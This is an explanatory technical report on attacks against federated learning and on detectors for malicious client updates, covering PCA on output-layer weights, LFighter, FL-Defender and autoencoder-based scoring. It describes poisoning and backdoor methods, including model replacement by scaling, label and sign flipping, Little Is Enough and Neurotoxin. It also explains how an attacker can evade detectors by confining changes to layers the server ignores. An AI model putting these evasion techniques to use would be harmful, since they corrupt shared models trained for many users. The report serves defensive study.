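# Detecting malicious model updates in federated learning: dimension reduction, classifiers and operating cost

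## Federated learning and how a client can corrupt it

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data that stays spread across many devices or organisations. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because typed messages and photographs are good training data for keyboards and photo apps, but their owners have good reason not to upload them. Hospitals and banks can use the same method to train a shared model without sharing their records.

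The server cannot inspect the clients' data or monitor their training, so an attacker who controls a client can send the server any update. A detector is a program on the server that looks for malicious updates before they reach the shared model.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random group of available clients and sends them the current model, a vector w of d parameters. Each client makes a few passes over its own data with stochastic gradient descent (many small adjustments, each reducing the model's error on a batch of examples) and ends up with slightly different parameters w_i. It sends back its update, the difference u_i = w_i − w. The server combines the updates, applies the result to w and starts the next round.

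The standard combining rule is federated averaging, a mean that gives more weight to clients with more data. If client i has m_i training examples, and the n clients in the round have M examples between them, then

w_new = w + (m_1/M)·u_1 + (m_2/M)·u_2 + … + (m_n/M)·u_n

Some systems have clients send their new parameter values instead of the differences. The result is the same because the averaging weights add up to one.

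Clients hold heterogeneous data. One person's typing is not a fair sample of everybody's, so even honest clients send updates that disagree. Uploading is also slow. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB/s or less, and to take part only a few times a day, while charging and on unmetered wi-fi.

As a running example, suppose n = 100 clients report in each round and the model has d = 11 million parameters, about the size of ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network. At 4 bytes per parameter, each update is 44 MB. A phone uploading at 1 MB/s needs 44 seconds to send it, and the server receives 4.4 GB per round.

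### How one update drags the mean

For example, ten clients with equal amounts of data each send an update for a single parameter. Nine are benign and send 0.06, 0.07 and so on up to 0.14, which add up to 0.90. If the tenth sent 0.10, the mean would be 0.10 and the parameter would rise by that amount. An attacker who controls the tenth client and wants the parameter to fall by 1.0 sends −10.9 instead, which makes the sum −10 and the mean −1.0.

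Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved in general that if the server combines updates with any fixed set of non-zero weights, a single client can make the result equal any vector it likes. As above, the attacker works out the other clients' combined contribution, subtracts it from the target and divides by its own weight.

Doing this exactly requires knowing the other updates, which a real attacker rarely will, but an approximation works nearly as well. Sending −10, ten times the target, still gives a mean of −0.91. The attack gets easier late in training, when benign updates nearly cancel out and an attacker can ignore them and swap in a whole model. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists this technique as model replacement. With 100 equal clients, the scaling factor is 100.

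*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen platforms from companies and universities. All fourteen offer federated averaging, but eleven have no safeguard against malicious updates.

### What attackers send

An update a hundred times too long is easy to spot. Other attacks are quieter, and most of them need more than one client.

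In label flipping, the attacker relabels every example of one class in a client's data as another class, and the client then trains as usual. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, point out that this takes no expertise, since the attacker need not know the model's design or alter the training software. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with 50 clients, five of whom took part in each of 200 rounds. Malicious clients relabelled dogs as cats. Without an attack, the final model recognised 69.2% of the dogs. That figure fell by 3.2 points when 4% of clients were malicious and by 25.4 points at 20%, and it reached zero at 40%. Overall accuracy at 40% fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, because dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy could miss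 the attack.

In sign flipping, the malicious client trains honestly and then multiplies its update by −1. The update keeps its normal length, so a check on length does not detect it. If one of the ten clients above flips its update, the mean falls only from 0.10 to about 0.08. The attack does more harm as more clients join it. If 30 of 100 similar clients flip their updates, the model moves at roughly 40% of its normal speed, and if 50 do, the updates cancel and training stalls.

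In an additive noise attack, the client adds random numbers, usually from a Gaussian distribution, to its update. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, found it less damaging than sign flipping when the attackers held the same share of the weight. This is expected because independent noise from several clients partly averages out. Clients can also add a little noise legitimately, to protect privacy.

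A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into the model. The model behaves normally until an input contains a chosen feature, and then it gives the answer the attacker picked. In one test by Li and colleagues, malicious clients taught a tweet classifier to rate any tweet containing "I ate a sandwich" as positive. In another, they taught a model to classify handwritten sevens as fives. Poisoned data alone may not be enough to plant a backdoor. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bhagoji and others in which averaging diluted the poisoned signal until it had little effect. Backdoor attackers therefore often scale up their updates as well.

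Researchers usually classify these attacks by aim. An untargeted attack, such as sign flipping or additive noise, makes the model worse at everything or stops it from learning. Untargeted attacks are also called Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for machines that may behave arbitrarily. A targeted attack, such as a backdoor, changes the model's answers on particular inputs and leaves the rest alone so that nobody notices. Label flipping is targeted if the attacker swaps two chosen classes and untargeted if the attacker shuffles labels at random.

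Li and colleagues derived that, for a linear model, the average shift an attack causes is proportional to both the malicious clients' share of the total weight and the distortion they add. They concluded, optimistically, that an attacker must choose between a small distortion that does little harm and a large one that stands out. This argument holds up well for crude noise but is much weaker for attackers who coordinate.

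Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, describe an attack called Little Is Enough. The attacker measures the mean and spread of the updates on the clients they control, and sends the mean plus a modest multiple of the spread. Each malicious update is close to the range of honest updates, but all of them are shifted in the same direction. In results that Nguyen and colleagues collected, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under federated averaging fell from 76.9% to 52.1% when 20% of clients did this. A detector called LD-SFL brought it back up to 70.4%.

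### Limiting influence or removing clients

A server can use robust aggregation, which replaces the mean with a combining rule that limits how far malicious updates can shift the result, or it can try to identify those updates and exclude them.

Researchers often compare detectors against three robust aggregation rules. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter among the n updates. The trimmed mean sorts the n values of each parameter, drops a fixed fraction β at each end and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard analysis of both. Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of malicious clients the server allows for, and uses the lowest-scoring update as the result for the round.

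The median of the ten numbers above, which include −10.9, is 0.095. The trimmed mean with β = 0.1 drops −10.9 and an honest client's 0.14, and is also 0.095. Krum with f = 1 returns a value between 0.09 and 0.11. All three are close to the honest clients' mean of 0.10, whereas the plain mean was −1.0.

Krum's guarantee applies only when fewer than about half the clients are malicious and the honest updates agree closely enough. The second condition is hard to meet for large models. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues requires the length of the true gradient (the direction in which the model ought to move) to exceed η·√d·σ, where d is the number of parameters, σ is the typical noise in one parameter of an honest update, and η depends on the number of clients n and the number of malicious clients f. For n = 100 and f = 10, η is about 21, so the signal in a typical parameter must be at least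 21 times its noise. Clients that train on small private datasets will seldom reach that ratio. Krum may still work when they don't, but the proof no longer covers it.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues have since tightened the known bounds for Krum in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026). They also gave the first proof of robustness for MultiKrum, a variant that averages several low-scoring updates. Practitioners had long preferred MultiKrum without such a proof.

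Heterogeneous data also cause problems, because most of these rules assume that honest clients resemble one another. Li and colleagues object that Krum in particular can bias the model, because it builds each round on one client's update. Raj and colleagues list the loss of useful updates as a general drawback of these rules, and report that attackers who know only part of the system have still defeated Krum, the median and the trimmed mean by shaping their updates to suit the rule. Taking a median also does not identify the malicious client, so that client can return in the next round and, if the system pays participants, still be paid.

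A detector tries to classify each update as honest or malicious. If it classifies them correctly, malicious updates get no weight, the server can combine the rest with ordinary federated averaging, and the operator can ban the malicious clients. If it flags honest updates by mistake, the server discards them. These updates probably come from the clients with the most unusual data, which the model may have few other chances to learn from. Detection overlaps with robust aggregation, since Krum's scores could also be used to rank updates by how suspicious they are.

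### Reduction, then decision

The detectors examined in this report work in two stages. The reduction stage turns each update of d numbers into a much shorter vector. The decision stage then uses a threshold, a clustering method or a trained classifier to separate the n short vectors into benign and malicious.

Updates are reduced in dimension first partly because they are so large. Comparing every pair of 100 updates requires computing 4,950 distances over 11 million parameters each, or about 54 billion subtractions per round, before any analysis begins. Memory and energy are also constraints when the server is a small machine.

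The other reason is that a distance computed over millions of parameters changes very little when an attack alters only a few thousand of them. Suppose honest updates differ by independent noise of size σ in every parameter, and a malicious client shifts only the network's final layer, which has 5,130 parameters in a ten-class ResNet-18, by 3σ each. Across all 11 million parameters, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 22 million σ². The attack adds 46,000 σ², which increases the distance by about 0.1%. Clients with different amounts and kinds of data differ from one another by far more. If the comparison covers only the final layer, the malicious update is 2.3 times as far from an honest one as two honest ones are from each other.

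Dimension reduction works only if it keeps the parts of the update that reveal an attack. The simplest reduction is a surrogate vector, which keeps only some of the parameters. Li and colleagues chose theirs by random sampling and acknowledged that it may not give the best representation. Other designs compute new numbers from the whole update. Principal component analysis (PCA), for instance, projects the data onto the few directions in which they vary most. LD-SFL picks out the neurons that changed most, applies PCA to them and passes the result to a classifier. The decision stage cannot recover what the reduction discards, so an attacker who knows which parameters the server ignores can hide malicious changes there.

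All of this presupposes that the server can read individual updates. Secure aggregation, cryptography that reveals only their sum, takes that away.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose 10 of the 100 updates in a round are malicious, and a detector flags 17 updates, 8 malicious and 9 benign.

| Measure | Definition | In this round |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | malicious updates flagged, out of all malicious updates | 8 of 10 = 80% |
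| False-alarm rate | benign updates flagged, out of all benign updates | 9 of 90 = 10% |
| Precision | malicious updates flagged, out of all flagged updates | 8 of 17 = 47% |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate) | 0.59 |

Precision, and therefore F1, depends heavily on how many attackers there are. If only one update in 100 is malicious, the same detector raises about 12.5 false alarms for every true one, and its precision falls to 7%. Researchers often test with 20% to 50% of clients malicious, which Chen and colleagues argue is unrealistic. They calculate that when 10 clients are drawn at random from a pool of 100, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of placing at least four malicious clients in a round. A high F1 score with 30% of clients malicious may therefore be a poor guide to performance in a deployment where one client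 in a thousand is compromised.

Two more measures describe the final model. Its accuracy is the share of ordinary test examples that it classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs, such as images with a backdoor trigger, for which it gives the attacker's chosen answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Sagar, Li and colleagues, 2023) sensibly reports both, because a successful backdoor barely changes accuracy. Chen and colleagues add that the success rate in the last round can be misleading. In their experiments under realistic conditions, attacks became unstable from round to round, and some visibly reduced the model's ordinary performance, which would reveal the attack.

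### Three kinds of classifier

The decision stage can use three kinds of classifier. An unsupervised classifier needs no labelled examples and looks for outliers among the updates in a round. A one-class classifier learns only from benign updates and flags updates that do not resemble them. A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of both benign and malicious updates.

Labelled malicious updates are hard to obtain. The server never sees the data behind an update, so it cannot check whether a strange one came from an attacker or an unusual user. Li and colleagues stress in their 2020 paper on detection that nobody can accurately predict what malicious updates will look like. Updates also change during training and have a different shape for every model, so examples from one project transfer poorly to the next. Benign examples are easier to obtain. Li and colleagues assume that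 the server has a public dataset, trains on it centrally and records the resulting updates. An operator can also generate malicious examples by attacking a simulated copy of the system, but the training set then contains only the attacks that the operator thought of.

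## Principal component analysis against mislabelled data

An attacker who only relabels training data has little control over the resulting update. The false labels leave traces in it that are strongest in a small, predictable part of the network. Tolpegin and colleagues built a detector based on these traces. Their server keeps only the parameters that feed one output of the network, pools them over many rounds and uses PCA to reduce each update to a point on a two-dimensional plot. In their experiments, the malicious updates formed a separate cluster.

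### Where a flipped label shows

The last layer of an image classifier has one output node for each class. The earlier layers turn an image into a vector of features, h. Each output node multiplies h by its own weights and adds a constant, the bias, to get a score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Training compares these probabilities with the label. Under cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, the gradient for the weights of node k on a single image is

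(p_k − y_k)·h

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k, and y_k is 1 if the image's label is k and 0 otherwise. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, used this formula to explain why label flipping is easiest to see in the last layer.

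Suppose the model gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat". With the correct label, the factor p_k − y_k is −0.3 at the dog node, so training adds a multiple of 0.3·h to that node's weights. If a malicious client has relabelled the photograph as a cat, the factor is +0.7 and training subtracts a multiple of 0.7·h. At the cat node, the relabelling changes the factor from +0.2 to −0.8. The factors at the other eight nodes stay the same because y_k is 0 for them under both labels. One flipped label therefore changes the last layer's gradient by +h at the dog node and −h at the cat node.

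Over many training steps, the difference caused by mislabelling spreads to the earlier layers, where it mixes with all the other changes that training makes. Jebreel and colleagues had one client train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs twice from the same starting point, first with correct labels and then with its cats relabelled as dogs. The two complete updates had almost the same length, and the angle between them was 0.41 degrees. The angle was 69 degrees in the output layer alone, 115 degrees for that layer's cat and dog nodes, and 18 degrees for its other eight nodes.

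### How PCA works

To find the directions in which the data vary most, PCA first centres them by subtracting the mean of all the points. It then finds the unit vector v for which the projections v·x_i of the centred points x_i have the largest variance. This vector is the first principal component. It is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix

C = (1/n)·(x_1 x_1ᵀ + x_2 x_2ᵀ + … + x_n x_nᵀ)

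An eigenvector of the covariance matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and the leading eigenvector is the one it stretches most. The stretching factor, or eigenvalue, equals the variance of the data projected onto that eigenvector. The second principal component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first.

As an example, take five updates with only two parameters each. Four are honest and one is malicious. Their mean is (0.6, 0.0).

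| Update | Original | Centred | Projection on the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1.0, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.4 |
| Honest | (0.9, −0.1) | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.3 |
| Honest | (1.1, 0.0) | (0.5, 0.0) | 0.5 |
| Honest | (1.0, 0.0) | (0.4, 0.0) | 0.4 |
| Malicious | (−1.0, 0.0) | (−1.6, 0.0) | −1.6 |

The squares of the centred first coordinates add up to 3.22, those of the second coordinates to 0.02, and the products of the two coordinates to 0.01. Dividing by five gives a covariance matrix with 0.644 and 0.004 on the diagonal and 0.002 off it. Its leading eigenvector is (1.000, 0.003), almost exactly the horizontal axis, and 99.4% of the total variance lies along it. Each update's position along this axis is enough here to separate the malicious client from the honest ones.

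The projections do not show which side is malicious. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the server has to assume that the larger group is honest. The malicious update has also moved the mean from 1.0 to 0.6, so the honest updates are not centred on zero either.

PCA picks up variance from any source. If the first two honest updates were (1.0, 2.0) and (0.9, −2.0), the leading direction would be almost vertical, and the five projections would be 2.0, −2.0, 0.0, 0.0 and −0.1, with the malicious update in the middle of the honest ones. Its projection on the second component would be −1.6, so a plot of both components would still separate it. When updates have hundreds of parameters, a two-component plot shows an attack clearly only if the attack is among the largest sources of variation.

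Before PCA, Tolpegin and colleagues also divide each centred parameter by its standard deviation, so that parameters with large values do not dominate. This also magnifies parameters that contain only noise. In the five-update example, it gives the noisy second parameter the same weight as the first. The leading direction becomes the diagonal, and the malicious update projects to −1.4 while the honest ones project to values between −0.9 and 1.5. Standardising does less harm when there are many parameters and the attack moves a lot of them together. If an attack gave every pair of 128 standardised weights a correlation of only 0.2, the variance along the first component would be 1 + 127 × 0.2 = 26.4, against 0.8 along each of the others.

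### The experiment

As described earlier, Tolpegin and colleagues had 50 clients and chose five per round. Each chosen client made one pass over its own data. Besides CIFAR-10, they used Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They divided each training set among the clients at random, so every client had close to the same mix of classes. For each dataset they tried three pairs of source and target class, and averaged most results over ten runs.

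The attacks did little damage outside the two classes involved. With 10% of clients malicious, the share of source-class images that the model recognised fell by about 6 percentage points for all three CIFAR-10 pairs and by 2 to 10 points on Fashion-MNIST. The combined change in the other eight classes was at most 0.34 points. Classes that the clean model already confused were not reliably easier to attack. The clean model mistook 200 dogs for cats but only 16 aeroplanes for birds, yet with 40% of clients malicious, recognition fell by 73 points for aeroplanes and 69 for dogs.

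The timing of the attack mattered more. When the malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered soon after they left and usually finished as good as a clean one. When they joined later, the outcome depended largely on who took part at the end. The final model recognised 57.5% of dogs if the last round included at least one malicious client, and 73.1% if it included none. An attacker can exploit this by keeping compromised devices online when honest ones are not. It also means that a server that identifies malicious clients late can still repair the model by banning them.

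The detector works as follows:

1. For every client in rounds 10 to 200, the server subtracts the global model from the client's new parameters.
2. It keeps only the parameters connected to the output node of the class it suspects. Each output node has 128 weights in the CIFAR-10 network and 1,568 in the Fashion-MNIST network.
3. It pools these short vectors over all the rounds and standardises them.
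4. It applies PCA with two components and plots the result.

Tolpegin and colleagues drew the plots for both datasets with 2%, 4%, 10% and 20% of clients malicious. In all eight plots, the malicious updates formed a cluster visibly apart from the honest ones. The 2% case is the most impressive because only one client in 50 is malicious, and it would contribute about 19 of the 950 points that 190 rounds produce.

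Pooling updates across rounds has an advantage over judging each round alone. With 20% of clients malicious, five random picks include three or more malicious clients in roughly one round out of 20. The assumption of an honest majority would fail in those rounds, but over the whole run honest updates outnumber malicious ones four to one. Tolpegin and colleagues did not see gradient drift, their term for updates changing as the model learns, which might make early and late updates form separate clusters. This may be partly because of the algorithm's first step. As published, it subtracts the global model as it stands after the round, which is the average of that round's clients, and this removes whatever movement the five have in common.

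### Gaps in the evidence

The evidence for the detector is those eight plots. Tolpegin and colleagues report no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and they give no rule for separating the two clusters. They could colour the malicious points because they had chosen the malicious clients themselves. A real server would not know which clients were malicious, so its plot would have only one colour, and somebody would have to judge whether it showed one cluster or two.

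That judgement also needs a baseline, but every plot includes an attack. PCA always finds some direction of greatest spread, so an operator would want to know what the plot looks like when nobody is attacking or when the server has picked the wrong class. When the source class is unknown, the server has to repeat the analysis for each class, so many of the plots will be for the wrong one. That means ten plots for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for the much larger ImageNet dataset. A phone keyboard that predicts the next word would need a plot for every word in its vocabulary. The repetitions can run in parallel, but a person still has to look at the plots, and the more there are, the more likely it is that one will look suspicious by chance.

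Tolpegin and colleagues suggest that the server could do the analysis before it combines the updates in each round, but they tested an easier case. Their plots use updates from the whole run, whereas a server working live would have five points after its first round and 50 after ten. They also never trained a model with the detector switched on. They base their claim that it protects the model on the recovery they saw when attackers stopped after round 75.

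They also left to future work clients with heterogeneous data, attackers who relabel only some of their examples, and other kinds of attack. Heterogeneous data is the most serious of these, since it adds variance that has nothing to do with an attack. Partial relabelling looks less worrying, because it weakens the attack as well as the signal. In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) found that plain averaging on CIFAR-10 reached 73.6% accuracy when 40% of clients flipped a quarter of their labels, against 44.2% when those clients flipped all of them. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) studied a system where clients retrained only the last layer, and also found that flipping did real damage only when attackers relabelled most of the source class.

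### From a plot to a decision

Later researchers replaced the two jobs that Tolpegin and colleagues left to a person, which were choosing the class and reading the plot.

Jebreel and colleagues automated the choice of class in a detector now known as LFighter. For each output node, the server adds up the lengths of all the clients' gradients, and it takes the two nodes with the largest totals as the likely source and target classes. This works because honest and malicious clients pull these two nodes in opposite directions, so the errors there stay large while the errors at the other nodes shrink as the model improves. The server then separates the clients by clustering their gradients for those two nodes.

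LFighter also has the detection figures that the 2020 study lacks, reported by a rival group. Rahman and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, eight of which paired up the classes and swapped the labels within each pair. When all clients had the same mix of classes, LFighter identified every attacker and excluded no honest client. This is good evidence that the output layer contains enough information to catch label flipping under the conditions Tolpegin and colleagues studied. The detection rate fell to 46% when the data were moderately uneven across clients.

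*FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) kept PCA and automated the reading of the plot. Its server uses the whole last layer, so it does not have to guess a class. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of clients, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. PCA then reduces each client's row of similarities to two numbers. The server scores each client by how closely its point aligns with the median of all the points, and adds the score to a running total. Clients in the lowest quarter of the totals get zero weight in the average, and the rest get weights that rise with their totals.

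With four of 20 clients relabelling dogs as cats and identically distributed data, the resulting model recognised 65.1% of dogs, against 44.0% under federated averaging. That is also higher than the 63.6% that averaging reached without an attack, though the difference is small enough to be noise. The fixed cut-off is crude because it excludes about a quarter of the clients whether or not anyone is attacking. This barely reduced overall accuracy without an attack (76.8%, against 76.9% for averaging) because the clients' data were interchangeable.

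### Choosing the layer is a reduction too

In all of these designs, the server discards most of the update before running PCA. Each output node of the running example's ResNet-18 has 513 parameters, a tenth of the last layer. Keeping one node cuts an update from 11 million numbers to 513, a factor of about 21,000. PCA then cuts 513 to two, a factor of about 260. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the decision to keep one node, made before seeing any data.

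Keeping only the last layer of each update makes pooling practical. Storing 190 rounds of complete updates from 100 clients would take 836 GB, while storing their last layers takes about 390 MB. Building the covariance matrices for all ten classes from those 19,000 updates takes about 50 billion multiplications, roughly as many as comparing every pair of complete updates in a single round. Clients still upload complete updates, so only the server saves storage and computation. Rahman and colleagues timed several methods on the same 20 ResNet-18 updates, using one desktop processor. Plain averaging took 183 milliseconds, LFighter took 214, and MultiKrum, which compares complete updates, took 4,109.

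The detector misses any changes outside the chosen layer. Tolpegin and colleagues assume an attacker who can change data but not software, and such an attacker cannot keep false labels from affecting the output layer. But an attacker who controls the training software could train one model honestly and another with a backdoor, then send the honest model's last layer with the other model's earlier layers. The detector would then receive exactly the numbers that an honest client would have sent. Random projection mixes all the parameters together, so it does not leave out any particular layer.

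Backdoors are harder to see in the last layer, even when the attacker doesn't try to hide them. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer point out that a backdoor attacker relabels only the images that contain the trigger and trains correctly on the rest. The two groups of images push the weights at the source class's node in opposite directions, and their effects partly cancel out. FL-Defender still handled backdoors well on identically distributed CIFAR-10, but neither it nor any of the methods they compared it with did so when the data were uneven.

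Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, argue that detectors should not rely on a fixed choice of layer, because backdoors concentrate in a few layers that vary with the attack and the state of the model. One detector they compare against is FedGrad, which relies on final-layer gradients. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, FedGrad caught every malicious client in two ordinary backdoor attacks but also flagged more than half of the honest ones. It caught 1% of malicious clients in Neurotoxin, a backdoor attack that confines its changes to parameters that honest clients rarely alter.

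That 1% is weaker evidence against the last layer than it looks, because FedGrad flagged 98% of the honest clients in the same test. A detector with no useful signal would flag honest and malicious clients at about the same rate, so FedGrad seems to have separated the two groups and then discarded the wrong one. The fault may lie in its decision rule as much as in its choice of layer.

FedSurrogate chooses layers again in every round. For each layer, the server computes the average cosine distance between clients, and it keeps the five layers where this distance is largest relative to the typical layer. With further filtering, this caught 99% of the malicious clients in the Neurotoxin test and flagged 8.3% of the honest ones. But the server has to compare every pair of clients on every candidate layer before choosing, so it loses much of the computational saving of a fixed choice.

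The blind spot disappears in systems where clients train only the last layer. Perifanis and Pavlidis studied one in which ten clients adapted a pretrained image model to recognise sketches. The clients updated 12,810 of its 970,762 parameters and left the rest frozen, so an attacker could not hide a change elsewhere. Backdoors were also fairly weak. The trigger worked on 21.9% of test images when 30% of clients were malicious, and on only 54.7% when all of them were.

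## Autoencoders trained on clean updates

A PCA plot can show that updates form two clusters, but not which one is honest. A server that has seen many honest updates can instead check whether each new one resembles them. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and the Chinese online bank WeBank, built such a detector in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*. Li and colleagues presented a second version in 2020, in the paper on detecting malicious clients cited in earlier sections. Both detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. The network rebuilds an update accurately if it resembles the training examples, so the server treats a badly rebuilt update as suspicious.

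### How an autoencoder scores an update

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns a long input x into a short vector, the code, and the decoder turns the code back into a vector x̃ of the original length. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the input and its rebuilt version:

Err(x) = ‖x − x̃‖²

The code is too short to hold the full input, so the network can reconstruct its training examples well only by learning their regularities. Suppose honest clients send updates for two parameters, and the two values are always nearly equal, as in (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). An autoencoder with a one-number code can learn to store the average of the two values and output it twice.

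| Update | Code | Rebuilt as | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (2.2, 1.8) | 2.0 | (2.0, 2.0) | 0.08 |
| Malicious (3.0, 1.0) | 2.0 | (2.0, 2.0) | 2.0 |

Both values in the malicious update are within the normal range. Only the combination is odd, and the reconstruction error shows it.

PCA can do the same job as an autoencoder if the server projects an update onto the first few components and then converts the result back to the original dimensions. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) explains that a fully trained autoencoder with only linear layers ends up using the same directions as PCA. Non-linear layers let an autoencoder follow curved patterns as well.

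A variational autoencoder adds randomness. For each number in the code, its encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² instead of a single value. The network draws the code at random from these normal distributions and decodes the draw. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, which for each number in the code is

½·(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. The same input gives a slightly different code each time, so the decoder has to work for a range of similar codes, which makes it harder for the network to memorise single examples. According to *F-ACVAE* (2026), which applies the method to intrusion detection in networks of small devices, a heavier penalty produces more compact representations of normal traffic. But when reconstruction errors are very small, training concentrates on the penalty and the network learns to ignore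 its input, according to Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025) in *FL-CLEANER*. They start the penalty's weight at zero and raise it later in training.

### From error to weight

In the 2019 study, the server first converts each client's error into an anomaly score:

A_i = (1 + Err_i) / (1 + Err_min)

Err_min is the smallest error in the round, so the best-rebuilt client scores 1 and all the others score at least that. The server can then replace the usual weights in federated averaging with credit scores:

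c_i = m_i·A_i^(−L) / (m_1·A_1^(−L) + … + m_n·A_n^(−L))

As before, m_i is the number of training examples that client i holds. The constant L controls how fast a client's weight falls as its anomaly score rises, and Li and colleagues set it to 2.

The alternative is a threshold T, for which they used the mean of the round's anomaly scores:

c_i = 0 if A_i > T, and c_i = m_i/M otherwise

If three clients have equal amounts of data and errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 3.0, the mean anomaly score is 1.88, so the threshold rule excludes only the third client.

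| Client | Error | Anomaly score A | A^(−2) | Credit score | Share under the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 48.2% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 48.2% | 50% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.64 | 0.076 | 3.6% | 0% |

The weights in the last column are rescaled, a step that the published rule leaves out. With m_i/M as printed, the two remaining clients have weights of one third each, which add up to two thirds. If clients send whole parameter values, every parameter in the model shrinks by a third unless the server rescales the weights.

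Credit scores penalize clients with unusual data less. A client with an error of 0.5 would keep 54% of a typical client's weight. They also leave the attacker some influence, which grows with the amount of data the attacker reports. If the third client reported ten times as much data as each of the others, its share would be 27%. Li and colleagues recommend a larger L in such cases, and L = 4 would cut the share to 2.8%.

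The size of the errors matters too, because the formula adds 1 to each of them. Errors of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.03 have the same proportions as those in the table, but the third client would keep 32% of the weight. An operator who uses credit scores therefore has to check that reconstruction errors are not far below 1. The threshold rule doesn't have this problem, since comparing the anomaly scores with their mean gives the same result as comparing the errors with their mean.

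### The 2019 experiment

Li and colleagues tested both rules on FEMNIST, a collection of about 800,000 handwritten letters and digits from 3,500 people. Each writer is one client, with 229 images on average, so the data naturally differ between clients. Twenty clients took part in each round, and 30% of them behaved abnormally. In separate tests, the abnormal clients flipped the sign of their model weights, added Gaussian noise, or trained in the direction that increases the model's error.

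The autoencoder took as input 3,000 weights, sampled at random from the image classifier's last convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across the image). Its four hidden layers had 64, 32, 32 and 64 units.

Both rules gave more accurate models than Krum, the trimmed mean and the geometric median under all three attacks. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, was the best of the robust aggregation rules. Under sign flipping, the detector beat it by 10% or more in accuracy. With the threshold rule, the model was almost as accurate as one trained by federated averaging without attackers.

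These results are for the finished model, and Li and colleagues did not report how many abnormal clients the detector caught or how many honest ones it flagged. They trained the autoencoder on updates the server had collected before detection began, but did not explain how a server would know those updates were clean.

### Why the server samples the weights first

The 3,000-number surrogate vector makes the method practical by keeping the autoencoder small. The autoencoder's layers have 3,000 × 64 + 64 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 64 + 64 × 3,000 weights, or about 389,000, which take up 1.6 MB. Nearly all of them connect the input and output to the 64-unit layers, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the input. With all 11 million parameters of the running example as input, the same design would need about 1.4 billion weights, or 5.6 GB, making the detector 128 times as large as the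 model it protects.

Scoring 100 updates takes about 39 million multiplications with the small network and 141 billion with the large one. Ten thousand complete updates take up 440 GB of training data, while their surrogate vectors take up 120 MB. The large network, with its 1.4 billion weights, would also be hard to train on ten thousand examples without memorising them.

Random sampling preserves the traces of an attack that changes the whole update, such as sign flipping, because any 3,000 parameters will show it. It does badly when the change is concentrated in a few parameters. If an attacker alters only the 5,130 parameters in the final layer of the running example's ResNet-18, a random sample of 3,000 from all 11 million will include one or two of them on average. The detector that Li and colleagues described in 2019 instead received about a third of the 9,216 weights in one layer.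 This sample covers that layer well but, like the output-layer detectors in the previous section, the detector misses changes confined to other layers.

### The 2020 experiment

The second detector is a variational autoencoder with a code of 100 numbers. Its encoder and decoder each have two hidden layers of 500 units. Li and colleagues dropped the credit scores and kept the threshold. The server excludes every update whose reconstruction error is above the mean for that round and combines the rest with federated averaging.

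The tests used 100 clients per round on three tasks. The model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was a logistic regression, and most clients had examples of only two digits. FEMNIST used a convolutional network, and Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled by mood, used a recurrent network. In the untargeted tests, 30 or 50 of the 100 clients were malicious and either added noise to their updates or flipped the sign. The backdoor tests had 30 attackers on FEMNIST and Sentiment140 and 20 on MNIST.

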